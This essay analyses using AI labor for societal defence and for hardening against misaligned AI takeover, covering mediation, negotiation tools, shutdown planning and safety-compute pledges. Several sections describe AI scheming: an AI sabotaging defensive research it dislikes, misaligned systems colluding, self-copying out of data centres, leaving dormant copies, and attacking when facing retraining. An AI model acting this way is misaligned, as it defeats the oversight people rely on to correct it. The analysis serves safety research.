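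The main experiment on AI mediation, from 2024, involved more than 5,700 people. More than 56 percent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterward and that a demographically representative British sample gave similar findings. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight.

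A mediator of this kind could lower the cost of consulting the public on questions such as how to regulate AI at work. But the experiment measured what people thought of the statements and how their opinions changed. It didn't test whether the resulting policies were better, which is the kind of slow result Cotra had in mind. Some critics also reject agreement as the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe, who argues that a machine built to maximize agreement may conflict with Habermas's own idea of deliberation, in which people reason together freely without being steered toward consensus.

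People's time limits AI-mediated deliberation, as it does Community Notes. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves time, but people who never hear the other side's arguments can't be persuaded by them.

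### Negotiation, verification and public oversight

Forethought also proposes tools for bargaining between companies or countries, but offers no trials of them. An AI negotiator could consider far more possible agreements than a team of diplomats could, and could use information that neither side would tell the other. Suppose one AI company would pause development for up to six months if its rival paused for at least four. The rival would pause for up to five months if the first company paused for at least five. Neither wants to reveal the longest pause it would accept, because the other would push for it. A system that both trusted could take in each company's terms and announce only that both would accept a pause of five months each.

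The companies would then need to know that the pause was real. Forethought suggests using AI inspectors that could examine sensitive records without leaking them. An inspector might read a data center's logs and report only whether anyone had broken the agreement. Both sides would have to be sure which model was doing the inspecting and that nobody had tampered with its computer or its logs. Buterin observes that many technologies for securing hardware would also help verify treaties about it. Secure hardware also protects against hackers, so funders could support it even if they doubted that a treaty was coming.

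Public bodies need some of the same help. Asked about a rule that AI companies spend half their computing power on safety, Cotra replied that somebody would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing, which would take much deeper technical knowledge than today's regulators have. AI could help a small agency read thousands of experiment records, but the agency would still need a legal right to see them. Forethought suggests that people who understand AI join the institutions responsible for democratic oversight and help them automate their work.

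### Personal assistants and Yudkowsky's question

Buterin also wants each person to have an AI that runs on their device, acts only in their interest, and warns them about manipulation. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app that checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. A highly persuasive AI trying to influence someone would then face both that person and an assistant only slightly less capable than itself. He also hopes people will get their information from many separate sources, so that no single one can mislead everybody.

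An AI assistant can check a link or a payment address fairly easily. But it is hard to tell manipulation apart from a good argument, a problem Wei Dai identified. An assistant that objected to every persuasive message would be useless, and training it on its user's approval could teach it to flatter.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the discussion of Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that recent experience counts against such hopes. Some people have developed or deepened delusions in long conversations with chatbots, which he calls AI-induced psychosis. He asked where he could find an AI to talk them out of it, and why nobody had built one beforehand. He added that governments didn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous even after Covid, let alone invest heavily in defenses ahead of time.

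He was arguing against the belief that gradual AI progress will keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI, and the example is strong evidence against that belief. It is a weaker objection to deliberately assigning AI labor to defense, because the case for doing so already assumes that the market leaves gaps. Few people would have thought to pay for such a tool in advance, and someone experiencing a delusion might refuse to open it. Changing the chatbots so that they stop reinforcing delusions would probably protect more people than a separate assistant. Planners should still take the warning seriously, because the next harm of this kind may be just as hard to foresee.

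Buterin concedes that getting everyone to adopt defensive AI quickly would be very difficult, but he thinks a more modest goal may be enough. If the most important decisions all fall within one election cycle, the people who most need good tools are politicians, civil servants, and people at certain companies, including programmers. Many of the people he knows in these groups already consult several AI systems.

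Giving officials AI assistants is a good answer to the problem of slow adoption, because a foundation could equip a few thousand officials long before anyone could equip a few billion people. It does nothing for the lonely chatbot user, though, and little for voters, who can pressure officials to make bad decisions. It also makes the supplier of the assistants powerful, so officials would be wise to use products from several companies and compare their advice. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more basic doubt. In the scenario's disastrous ending, nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone.

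### When the wrong people cooperate

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. People plotting to seize a government, for example, have to find allies without alerting anyone who would report them. They could use a confidential negotiation tool to learn who was willing and on what terms, just as the two companies used one to learn about the five-month pause.

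Tools for making binding commitments carry further dangers. A group that could irrevocably commit to a threat could extort others, and its rivals would have a reason to commit first. Forethought also fears that humanity might use such tools to lock in important choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

The danger varies by tool. Public forecasts and Community Notes give a clique little advantage over its opponents, who can use them too, but secret bargaining and automatic enforcement could help it a lot. A funder could support the public tools without conditions but require a confidential negotiator to serve only known parties and keep records that a court could open. These requirements would remove some of the secrecy that makes the negotiator useful, and a determined group might build its own version anyway.

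### Harms that need political decisions

Buterin prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". Kokotajlo agrees where there is a choice, but notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because it isn't feasible to give everyone body armor. Several structural harms are similar because no product makes people immune to them.

Job loss is one problem that AI forecasting and mediation can't solve alone. Suppose a company spends $6 million a year on wages and replaces half of that labor with AI costing $1 million. It saves $2 million a year. A forecast could have warned the workers, and an AI mediator could help their town agree on what to ask for, but whether the workers get any of the $2 million still depends on taxes, labor law and who owns the company. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, remarked that the leaders of AI companies themselves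 keep saying society will need a new social contract.

Concentrated power is an even harder problem, because the people who would have to give it up may control the tools. Kokotajlo describes a world in which the executives of one or two AI companies, together with the US president, hold enormous unaccountable power because the AI systems obey them. He argues that if OpenAI's leaders cared a lot about preventing this, they would pioneer better ways of governing their own company and lobby to make those rules compulsory for all AI companies. He says they can avoid doing so because outsiders have no strong consensus that they should. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden replied that pressure from a few nonprofits would achieve little, but that pressure from most of civil society and the US government would have a substantial effect. AI tools could help such a coalition form and agree on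 its demands, but legislators would still have to pass the rules and courts enforce them.

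## Would the defenses hold against a misaligned AI, and would it build them?

Secure computers, clean air and protection against manipulation would hamper human criminals and also a rogue AI, meaning a misaligned system that acts outside its operators' control. But a very capable AI might find ways around these defenses, and people might have relied on that same AI to design them. Buterin, Kokotajlo and several others argued about both problems in July 2025.

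Carlsmith had already listed the kinds of hardening that AI labor could help with. Better cybersecurity would make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself out of the company that built it, or to take over other people's computers and run on them. AI monitors could look for signs of rogue activity, and other tools could detect and block attempts to manipulate people. Rapid tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment and far-UVC lamps would make a pandemic a less useful weapon. Competition from ordinary AI systems would also leave a rogue AI fewer ways to earn money and influence, though Carlsmith doubts that safety work should concentrate on this.

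These measures act at different stages of a takeover. People can still switch off an AI that can't copy itself out of its data center, whereas air filters matter only after it has released a virus. Someone worried mainly about misalignment would therefore probably start with security at the AI companies. Carlsmith also mentions that hardening would make cyberattacks more difficult, which is a drawback under some proposals for restraining rival AI projects, where each side would be able to use such attacks to sabotage the others.

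### Buterin's objection to the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its disastrous ending, an American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has aligned its AI. By 2030 an AI called Consensus-1 controls the world and is covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When people get in its way, it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, triggers the weapons with a chemical spray, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

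Buterin objected that AI 2027 gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they were, even though the same scenario includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, he argued, the second strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. He also imagined a wearable device that would make treatments on the spot and inject them. His estimate that such defenses could stop measles was too optimistic, but his argument doesn't require them to be that effective.

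He admitted that these defenses don't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized killer drones. He thought neither could give an AI a sudden, clean victory, and that it was easier to see how equally well-equipped defenders would respond to them.

Buterin didn't promise that people would win such a war, which he expected to be extremely dangerous. He argued only that a high chance of the attack at least partly failing would discourage an AI that already held a powerful position. For this to work, three conditions must hold:

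- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they aren't all puppets of the leading AI.
- The leading AI can't hack every country's defenses and disable them at once.
- The leading AI doesn't control the world's information so completely that nobody wants to work on defense.

Kokotajlo saw no contradiction in the scenario. He imagined the leading companies absorbing their competitors or driving them out of business during 2028. Wonderful technologies would still appear, but nearly all of them would come from misaligned AI systems working together. He agreed that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story. He also agreed that a well-prepared rival with a trustworthy AI could foil any particular plan, but he didn't expect such a rival to exist by then.

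He also thought that surviving the first attack would be much easier than winning the war. France might have a power grid that no AI could hack and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

### When the risk of failure would deter an AI

Deterrence depends on what the AI stands to lose as well as on its chance of winning. Suppose a defeated AI gets nothing, and let *c* be the value it places on continuing to cooperate, as a share of the value it places on victory. If it maximizes its expected gain, it attacks when its chance of success exceeds *c*. An AI that values cooperation at 60 percent of victory would not attack at a 50 percent chance of success. An AI that expects its developer to replace it next month gets almost nothing by waiting, so even a 5 percent chance looks attractive.

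Hardening can lower the chance that a misaligned AI's attack succeeds, but it doesn't give the AI anything to lose. Buterin's argument therefore applies best to an AI that already holds a powerful position, and is much weaker for one that expects retraining or deletion.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes paying AI systems to cooperate. Payment alone would be ruinous if an AI cared equally about every additional dollar, because a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would be worth half the universe to it. The paper therefore recommends training AI systems to value each additional dollar less than the one before. In its main example, an AI values wealth of *w* dollars at

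*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

The value the AI places on what it owns can never exceed 1, so owning the universe is worth barely more to it than owning $1,000. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise to pay. An offer worth about $394 today, or roughly 10 cents a day, is then enough to make it cooperate.

The AI must think that payment is more likely than victory, and hardening helps by making victory less likely. If better defenses cut its chance of success from 95 percent to 50, people need only convince it that they are slightly more than 50 percent likely to keep their promise to pay. Forethought acknowledges that payments won't restrain an AI that is almost certain to win. The plan also works only if companies can train risk aversion into a system whose other goals they failed to control. Forethought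 is cautiously optimistic that they can, mainly because many different levels of risk aversion would work and developers can easily tell which choices to reward.

Whether the defenses would hold also depends on what the AI would count as failure. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND described his team's attempt to work out how an AI could kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The team concluded that extinction would be very hard but possible, either with a combination of pathogens followed by attacks on isolated communities, or with a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases.

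Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that an AI would be in no hurry to complete the extinction once people had lost control, since it would have billions of years. The reply is right about deterrence, because the AI might consider an attack a complete success even if it left 800,000 scattered survivors. To deter it, defenders must be able to take away something it values, such as its computers.

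Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI trying to cause human extinction would have to keep running without human support. This gives people some protection until robots can maintain power stations and make chips, because an AI that caused a devastating pandemic would lose the workers who do those jobs now.

### Making a shutdown believable

People could threaten to cut off an AI's computers, networks or electricity. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be "impossible". He wants to harden systems so that the impossible cases become extremely costly ones instead. For example, robots could stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their authorization. Power plants could have physical shutdown switches that software can't override, and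 restarting a plant could require two people to be present.

A threat to shut off a country's electricity is unlikely to deter a misaligned AI if leaders would never carry it out. A shutdown could cut off life support and break the supply chains for food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore argues that food reserves, secure supplies of medicine and backup power would make the threat more credible. If he is right, these preparations could help deter a misaligned AI, and they would also be useful after an ordinary disaster.

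The shutdown must also be fast. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes a role-playing exercise whose participants included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. They took a few months to notice that an AI had gone rogue and unplug the world's servers. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and most players thought it would probably find a way to expand its power. A game can't establish what a real AI could do, but the players' delay is easy to believe.

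Slowing an AI down is useful only if people can respond in the time gained. Suppose better security keeps a rogue AI from spreading for six weeks. If governments need 12 weeks to detect it and shut it down, it still escapes. If switches and legal authority already in place cut the response to four weeks, the same security is enough to contain it. Gruetzemacher warns that the AI may still have left dormant copies on other devices, which could spread again if people reconnect the networks too soon.

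His framework doesn't cover how to detect the incident, and he acknowledges that no country could contain a widespread one without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Both problems would probably make the response slower than any national plan allows for.

### Would Buterin's conditions hold?

Buterin thought governments might all come to depend on one supplier for physical security, or might combine local systems with open-source technology. Finnveden doubted that local AI police could compete with a national AI military, but thought the military might use systems from several companies. Kokotajlo expected the United States not to insist on several suppliers, because doing so would slow it down in a race with China and officials would by then believe that OpenBrain's AI was aligned. He added that the AI would also be superhuman at lobbying them.

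Local ownership of robots may not give local control. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could put millions of robots in the service of an AI-enabled adversary. If every town buys police robots from the same manufacturer, an AI that compromises the manufacturer's updates may control all of them. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building in security from the start, favoring specialized robots over general-purpose ones, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They admit that almost all, if not all, comprehensive restrictions on robots' abilities would harm economic competitiveness.

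Against hacking, Buterin relied mainly on the prospect of formally verified software. Others look for defenses that would hold however intelligent the attacker is. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics and the limits of computation. In their thought experiment, two people exchange messages while an AI called AIvan tries to read them. As AIvan becomes more capable, the two people move their keys offline, shield their equipment and adopt post-quantum encryption.

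Finally, the defenders use a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, every message of that length is equally likely, so greater intelligence doesn't help. AIvan would have to get the key, perhaps by persuading someone who has it. The defenders can make this harder by requiring several people to approve each release of a key. If AIvan has a 10 percent chance of persuading any one person and needs three who decide independently, its chance is 0.1 percent. But if an argument that persuades one of them would persuade all three, its chance is still 10 percent.

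Vermeer and Heitzenrater want such defenses to delay attacks and make them harder to carry out and easier to detect, but don't claim the defenses would be impenetrable. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* objects that even human attackers have already beaten several of the proposed safeguards. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, reached machines that had no internet connection. The essay adds that replacing insecure systems could take years, and that an AI might invent weapons that cryptography offers no protection against.

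The objection holds for most existing infrastructure. A one-time pad can keep a message secret, but it doesn't protect the water supply. The essay still supports the attempt because, unlike alignment work at one company, defenses that worked would protect people from any dangerous AI, including one that a criminal had downloaded or that a government used to seize power.

Buterin's last condition, about information, depends on the loyal AI assistants he wanted decision-makers to have. Kokotajlo replied that no company in the scenario could supply them. OpenBrain's rivals had fallen too far behind, except perhaps the Chinese company DeepCent, whose AI was also misaligned. He thought American leaders would rightly distrust a Chinese assistant anyway. The condition therefore holds only if someone other than the leading AI's developer has a trustworthy AI that is nearly as capable.

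### Would the AI do the defensive work?

The alignment researcher Abram Demski made the most damaging objection to Buterin's plan. In the scenario, all the best AI systems belong to one coalition, and those same systems would develop the defenses. If a defense threatened to block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski added that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better method of attack than people could think of, so showing that defenses would stop the scenario's example attacks proves little. Another commenter imagined an AI that spends years making preparation look foolish while recording who owns air filters.

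Carlsmith calls the general problem differential sabotage. A power-seeking AI might do excellent work on making AI more capable and deliberately poor work on anything that would restrain it. Such sabotage is easier because good safety work is hard to tell from bad, which would be a problem even with a completely honest AI.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggested that OpenBrain could test its AI by asking it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of misalignment. The company could also train the AI not to hold back such ideas, and he hoped the training would carry over to other tasks. He thought a real company was unlikely to make this much effort, and he was unsure how much it would help.

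Kokotajlo expected the AI to get away with neglecting only the defensive projects that would stop its takeover, because it could conspicuously support many others. Some employees might become suspicious, but they would find it hard to distinguish an evil AI from one with reasonable priorities slightly different from their own. Finnveden answered that a company whose staff all supported defensive work would have a substantial effect on its AI. Kokotajlo accepted this but said he had imagined leaders who trusted the AI and only a few worried junior employees.

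Davidson's test would catch only some forms of sabotage. It can reveal that an AI left out an idea only if experts already know the idea is good, so it can't detect when the AI leaves out an idea that no person has had. Superhuman AI is valuable for defense partly because it might have such ideas. The test also doesn't show whether the AI works hard on a project after proposing it.

Recent evidence favors Kokotajlo on this point. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) suggests that people can't yet reliably notice when an AI undermines such work.

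The danger is smaller where people can test what the AI makes without relying on the AI. An engineer can measure how many particles a respirator filter stops, whoever designed it, and a proof checker can reject a faulty proof. But people can't quickly test advice about which threat deserves the most money. A company that doesn't fully trust its AI could therefore give it the work easiest to check, and use people or a different AI to set priorities.

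Thane Ruthenis argued that if a superintelligence gave people tools to verify its promises, it would design even mathematically checkable ones to exploit bugs in the checker or in human understanding. That seems far-fetched for a system slightly better than human experts, but nobody has a good way to rule it out for a vastly superior one.

### Could people use one AI against another?

The danger of sabotage would be smaller if several developers had comparable AI systems and at least one of those systems was trustworthy. Finnveden warned that if all the systems were misaligned, they could cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would cooperate with one another instead of with people. A single defector could expose the plot. People can also back their promises with courts and other institutions they intend to preserve, whereas a plotting AI has to win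 its partners' trust while lying and breaking the law.

Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer a large share of the world's future resources, even if preventing a takeover required it. He also expected the AI systems to arrange for each to keep some power over the others, which would make trust less necessary. Above some level of AI ability, he added, people would be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth about which. Davidson granted that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making deals and that people might not. But he pointed out that only a few people would need to agree to the offer, and an AI with modest wants wouldn't need a large share.

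Competition between AI systems may lead one to inform on others that are plotting, but people would still have to recognize the informer and offer it a better deal than the plotters could. This is most likely to work while people can check the informer's accusations, for instance by looking for copies of an AI on machines where it shouldn't be.

### What the disagreement depends on

Many of these disputes are about facts that people could learn or partly control, such as how far the leading AI would be ahead of its rivals. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too large for a defender to overcome. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to set a careful company back by more than that. A six-month delay seemed fine to Davidson, because building the physical infrastructure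 for a takeover, or for a defense against one, would take years.

They could both be right about different attacks. If an AI needs three years to build a robot army, a rival that reaches the same ability six months later still has two and a half years to respond. But if the AI needs only a weekend to disable every hospital and power grid by hacking, that rival would be too late to stop the attack.

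Rapid progress also makes each month of a lead matter more. If AI advances by ten ordinary years in one year, as Cotra thought possible, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old pace. The best current comparison is the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that freely downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. A rival company may be closer than that. Nobody knows whether these gaps would shrink or widen once AI was doing most of the research.

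Having more developers helps less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose four companies each have a 40 percent chance of building a trustworthy AI. If their chances are independent, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 40 percent. Demski expected a result close to the second case, because even hundreds of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. Using AI from several companies therefore protects people much less than it would if the companies trained their systems differently.

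People would also need to know which system to trust. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether people could learn to evaluate alignment by 2028 than whether they could build an aligned human-level AI themselves. A misaligned AI would have to keep them from discovering a reliable test. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain a system only somewhat smarter than people.

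Buterin saw these uncertainties as a reason not to let one company get far ahead. He thought defense was unrealistic exactly when nobody else could come close to keeping up. He therefore opposed racing to build a single dominant AI, even a supposedly aligned one, since nobody could resist it if it turned out to be misaligned. Kokotajlo shared this worry, but he thought offense would generally beat defense with AI, so he wanted international regulation of AI development and insisted that the most powerful systems be aligned. Spreading advanced AI widely would make a trustworthy rival more likely, but it would also give criminals better tools.

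### Safety, time or nothing

How much hardening achieves depends mainly on how capable the misaligned AI is and whether anyone has a trustworthy AI to set against it.

| The misaligned AI's position | What hardening buys | What else people need |
|---|---|---|
| It couldn't take over even if it tried | Safety from takeover | Monitoring and secure computers at AI companies |
| It might win but could easily fail | Time and some deterrence | A fast shutdown, and something for the AI to lose |
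| It far surpasses people, but a trustworthy AI is close behind | Possibly some time | Defenses that the trustworthy AI can build and run |
| It far surpasses people and has no trustworthy rival | Little or nothing | Success at alignment beforehand, or a decision not to build it |

At the lowest level, hardening can make an otherwise dangerous system harmless, which widens Carlsmith's sweet spot. The Claude models that broke into real computers in 2026 seem to belong at this level, since METR rated the risk of catastrophe as low mainly because the models weren't capable enough. Hardening doesn't prevent smaller harms, such as damage to the owners of hacked systems.

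In what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", which lies past the sweet spot, people depend on AI systems choosing not to take over. The danger is greater when an AI has many easy routes to power and needs few other systems to help it. Hardening can close some routes and make others riskier for the AI, so it is still valuable when the AI has a real chance of failing. It gives people time to investigate the AI, shut it down or improve its alignment. If they use the time only to train a more capable model, they may lose the protection that hardening gave them.

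Carlsmith expects that restricting what a superintelligence can do won't be enough, and that its motives will also have to be safe. The physical limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on would still exist, but people would need to have built nearly every important system around those limits before the AI arrived. If they had left that job to the misaligned AI, they would have no good reason to believe the defenses worked.

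## When to do the work and how much AI labor to commit

People have to finish some defenses before AI systems become too capable to contain. But research that takes people a year today may take better AI a few weeks. Whoever controls AI labor therefore has to decide which projects to start now, which to leave for later, and how much labor to commit.

### What to start now and what to leave

A workable rule is to start now on anything that takes a long time to deploy or needs the public's consent, such as stockpiles, changes to buildings, and treaties. Pure research can usually wait for better AI if people can check the results quickly.

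In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra argues that people should concentrate on the work future AI systems will be comparatively worst at, because those systems will understand the situation better than anyone does now and will think and act faster. Her examples are physical infrastructure and social consensus. One idea that would need consensus is a treaty between the United States and China under which AI would advance more slowly and do more protective work. She thinks it takes years for an idea like this to become familiar enough that leaders would think of asking an AI to work out the details.

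To see how much timing matters, suppose that a threat arrives in month 36 and that from month 18 AI can do research ten times as fast as people.

| Project | Research at human speed | Deployment | Ready if people start now | Ready if they wait for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that a core program is secure | 30 months | 4 months | Month 23.2 | Month 25 |
| Stockpiling respirators | 1 month | 24 months | Month 25 | Month 42.1 |
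| Negotiating a treaty | 3 months | 27 months | Month 30 | Month 45.3 |

People who start the software project now do 18 months of research before the AI arrives but finish only 1.8 months sooner than if they had waited. Waiting for AI makes the other two projects at least six months late, even though AI does their research almost instantly. In general, people can wait for AI and still finish in time if *A* + *R*/*s* + *D* is less than *T*, where *A* is the month when capable AI arrives, *R* is the research time, *s* is the speedup, *D* is the deployment time and *T* is when the threat arrives.

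MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about medicine in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, searching for drug candidates by hand helps only until that AI arrives and finds far more than the earlier work did. They also think nanotechnology will probably come late enough that preparing for it now has limited value, though they would like a few people to develop expertise in it.

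Some people would defer everything except alignment. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence would make other preparations irrelevant, and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that some problems will arrive before superintelligence. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence couldn't be asked to restore the balance of power, because the group would control it.

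Other opportunities disappear before AI can help with them. The United States and China could agree now that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will share the benefits and respect the other's sovereignty. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it, but once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share. The rule should therefore also include starting now where the danger will come before the helpful AI, or where the chance to act will soon be gone.

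### Difficult cases for the rule

Many projects have one part that should start now and another that can wait. IFP, an American policy institute, gives the example of formally verifying the software in all critical infrastructure. It judged this extremely expensive in 2025 but thought AI might suddenly make it affordable. It advised deferring the verification while building ways to measure when to start it and fixing the slow government purchasing that would delay the new software. Planners should repeat the cost estimate with every new generation of models, because a project worth deferring in 2025 may already be worth doing.

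Institutions also take a long time to prepare to use AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that civil servants working on sensitive matters in Britain and the United States can't easily use the strongest models available to the public. Cotra worries that AI companies will have much better tools than their regulators. Officials can change purchasing rules, arrange confidentiality and train staff before they know which model they'll use.

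IFP suggests waiting for a warning in some cases. If an early version of a model showed new abilities to help with biological weapons, that could trigger a build-up of protective equipment during the "adaptation buffer", the time before the ability becomes widely available. This works only if the buffer is longer than the deployment lag. In hacking, freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. If the buffer were that short, there would be time to distribute respirators already in storage, but not to spend two years building a stockpile.

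Starting early also risks building the wrong thing. Respirators are a fairly safe purchase, but a vaccine against one virus is riskier, and a custom security tool may be obsolete within months.

The rule is least helpful for alignment. Much of alignment is pure research, which suggests waiting. But people can't always check the results quickly, and they need some of the answers before they can trust AI to do the rest. So at least the work on detecting sabotage and checking AI research should start now.

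### Why more AI workers may not finish sooner

Extra workers help only with the parts of a project that they can do in parallel. Suppose a theoretical problem requires four discoveries, each depending on the one before. A single AI worker needs two months to search for each discovery and another month to test it before the next search can begin. The project takes 12 months.

If more workers share the searching but can't shorten the testing, the gains soon run out:

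| AI workers | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months |
| 100 | 4.08 months |
| 1,000 | 4.01 months |

Going from 100 workers to 1,000 saves about two days. This is an example of Amdahl's law, from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of the work has to happen in sequence at a fixed speed, adding workers can't make the whole job more than 1/*f* times as fast. Here a third of the work is testing, so the job can go at most three times as fast.

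AI systems that think faster would help more than additional systems of the same speed, because they could also shorten reasoning that has to happen in sequence. But they can't make cells grow faster or show in less than a year whether a drug is safe over a year. Rob Wiblin pointed out to Cotra that extra computing power can speed up a language model only so far, because the model produces one token after another.

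Human decisions are another fixed step. To illustrate technology speeding up while people don't, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's inventions arriving on schedule while everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, a two-year treaty negotiation would span 20 years' worth of technical change, and the finished treaty might cover systems that were no longer in use.

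An early start helps this kind of work more than a large team does. In the example, ten workers who start a month early finish before a thousand who start on time. A company can therefore keep many slow, sequential research projects going with little labor and save its large teams for work that divides easily, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws.

### Why companies might not redirect their labor

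Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that a company puts only 100 of its 100,000 AI workers on safety. People inside the company could see this as progress, because 100 might still be more safety labor than it had before. If the company had 1,000 human researchers, with 50 of them on safety, adding the AI workers would triple its safety staff to 150 but reduce their share of the total from 5 percent to 0.15 percent.

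In late 2025 Cotra said the companies didn't really have any quantitative claims about what fraction of their AI or human labor would go to safety once AI was speeding up research. Wiblin added that the useful period might be short, and that a company without a plan ready could spend it debating what to do.

Large corporations rarely make sudden changes, so Cotra would like them to steadily raise the share of their AI labor that goes to protective work as their models improve. To reach 50 percent, a company already at 20 percent has to multiply its share by two and a half, while a company at 0.1 percent has to multiply its share by 500, probably in the most competitive months of its existence.

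Companies could also make the shift together. Wiblin suggested a contract in which each would devote half its computing power to safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected this to raise serious antitrust problems, though Wiblin thought the law might make an exception.

Any percentage also needs a definition of which work counts. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. An agent that finds flaws in hospital software protects patients, but its successes can also become training data for a model that is better at hacking. If a company may count all such work, it can meet a generous target without changing its plans. Counting only projects that the company wouldn't have done for commercial reasons would partly solve this, but auditors would have to guess which projects those are.

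The quality of the labor matters too. A company could keep a promise of 20 percent by running an old model on chips nobody else wanted. Cotra would like companies to report separately the shares of human labor, internal AI use and fine-tuning effort that go to safety. Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to particular tasks, so the fine-tuning share would help show whether companies are making their models better at defense. A commitment should also specify whether protective projects get the company's best models as soon as its other researchers do.

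### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made the best-known numerical pledge in July 2023, when it promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligent AI over the next four years. A new Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, took on the work. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person and then scale up its work with a lot of computing power, so the pledge was an early promise of AI labor for safety.

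Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests and had never come close to giving it 20 percent.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have committed less than it seemed to, because the promise covered only 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023 and none of what it acquired later. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that the computing power available for running AI models grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. If OpenAI's supply grew at that rate, it would be 39 times as large after four years, and the promised amount would be about half a percent of the new total.

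The pledge also did not specify how much computing power the team should get each year, so OpenAI could refuse each request without clearly breaking its word. Outsiders had no regular figures to check and learned of the shortfall mainly from people who had left or who spoke to a reporter. A better pledge would have stated the team's share of current computing power for each quarter and let the team use it without asking again.

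### What companies had committed to by late 2026

Anthropic's newest commitments concern timing. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) The company did this mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that someone would have to steal to copy it. A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, noticed that Amodei's essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which is a transfer of human labor rather than AI labor.

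As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland reports his group's median estimates of how long each measure would delay both the full automation of AI research and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
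|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027, for every model improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All the figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more useful than the exact numbers.

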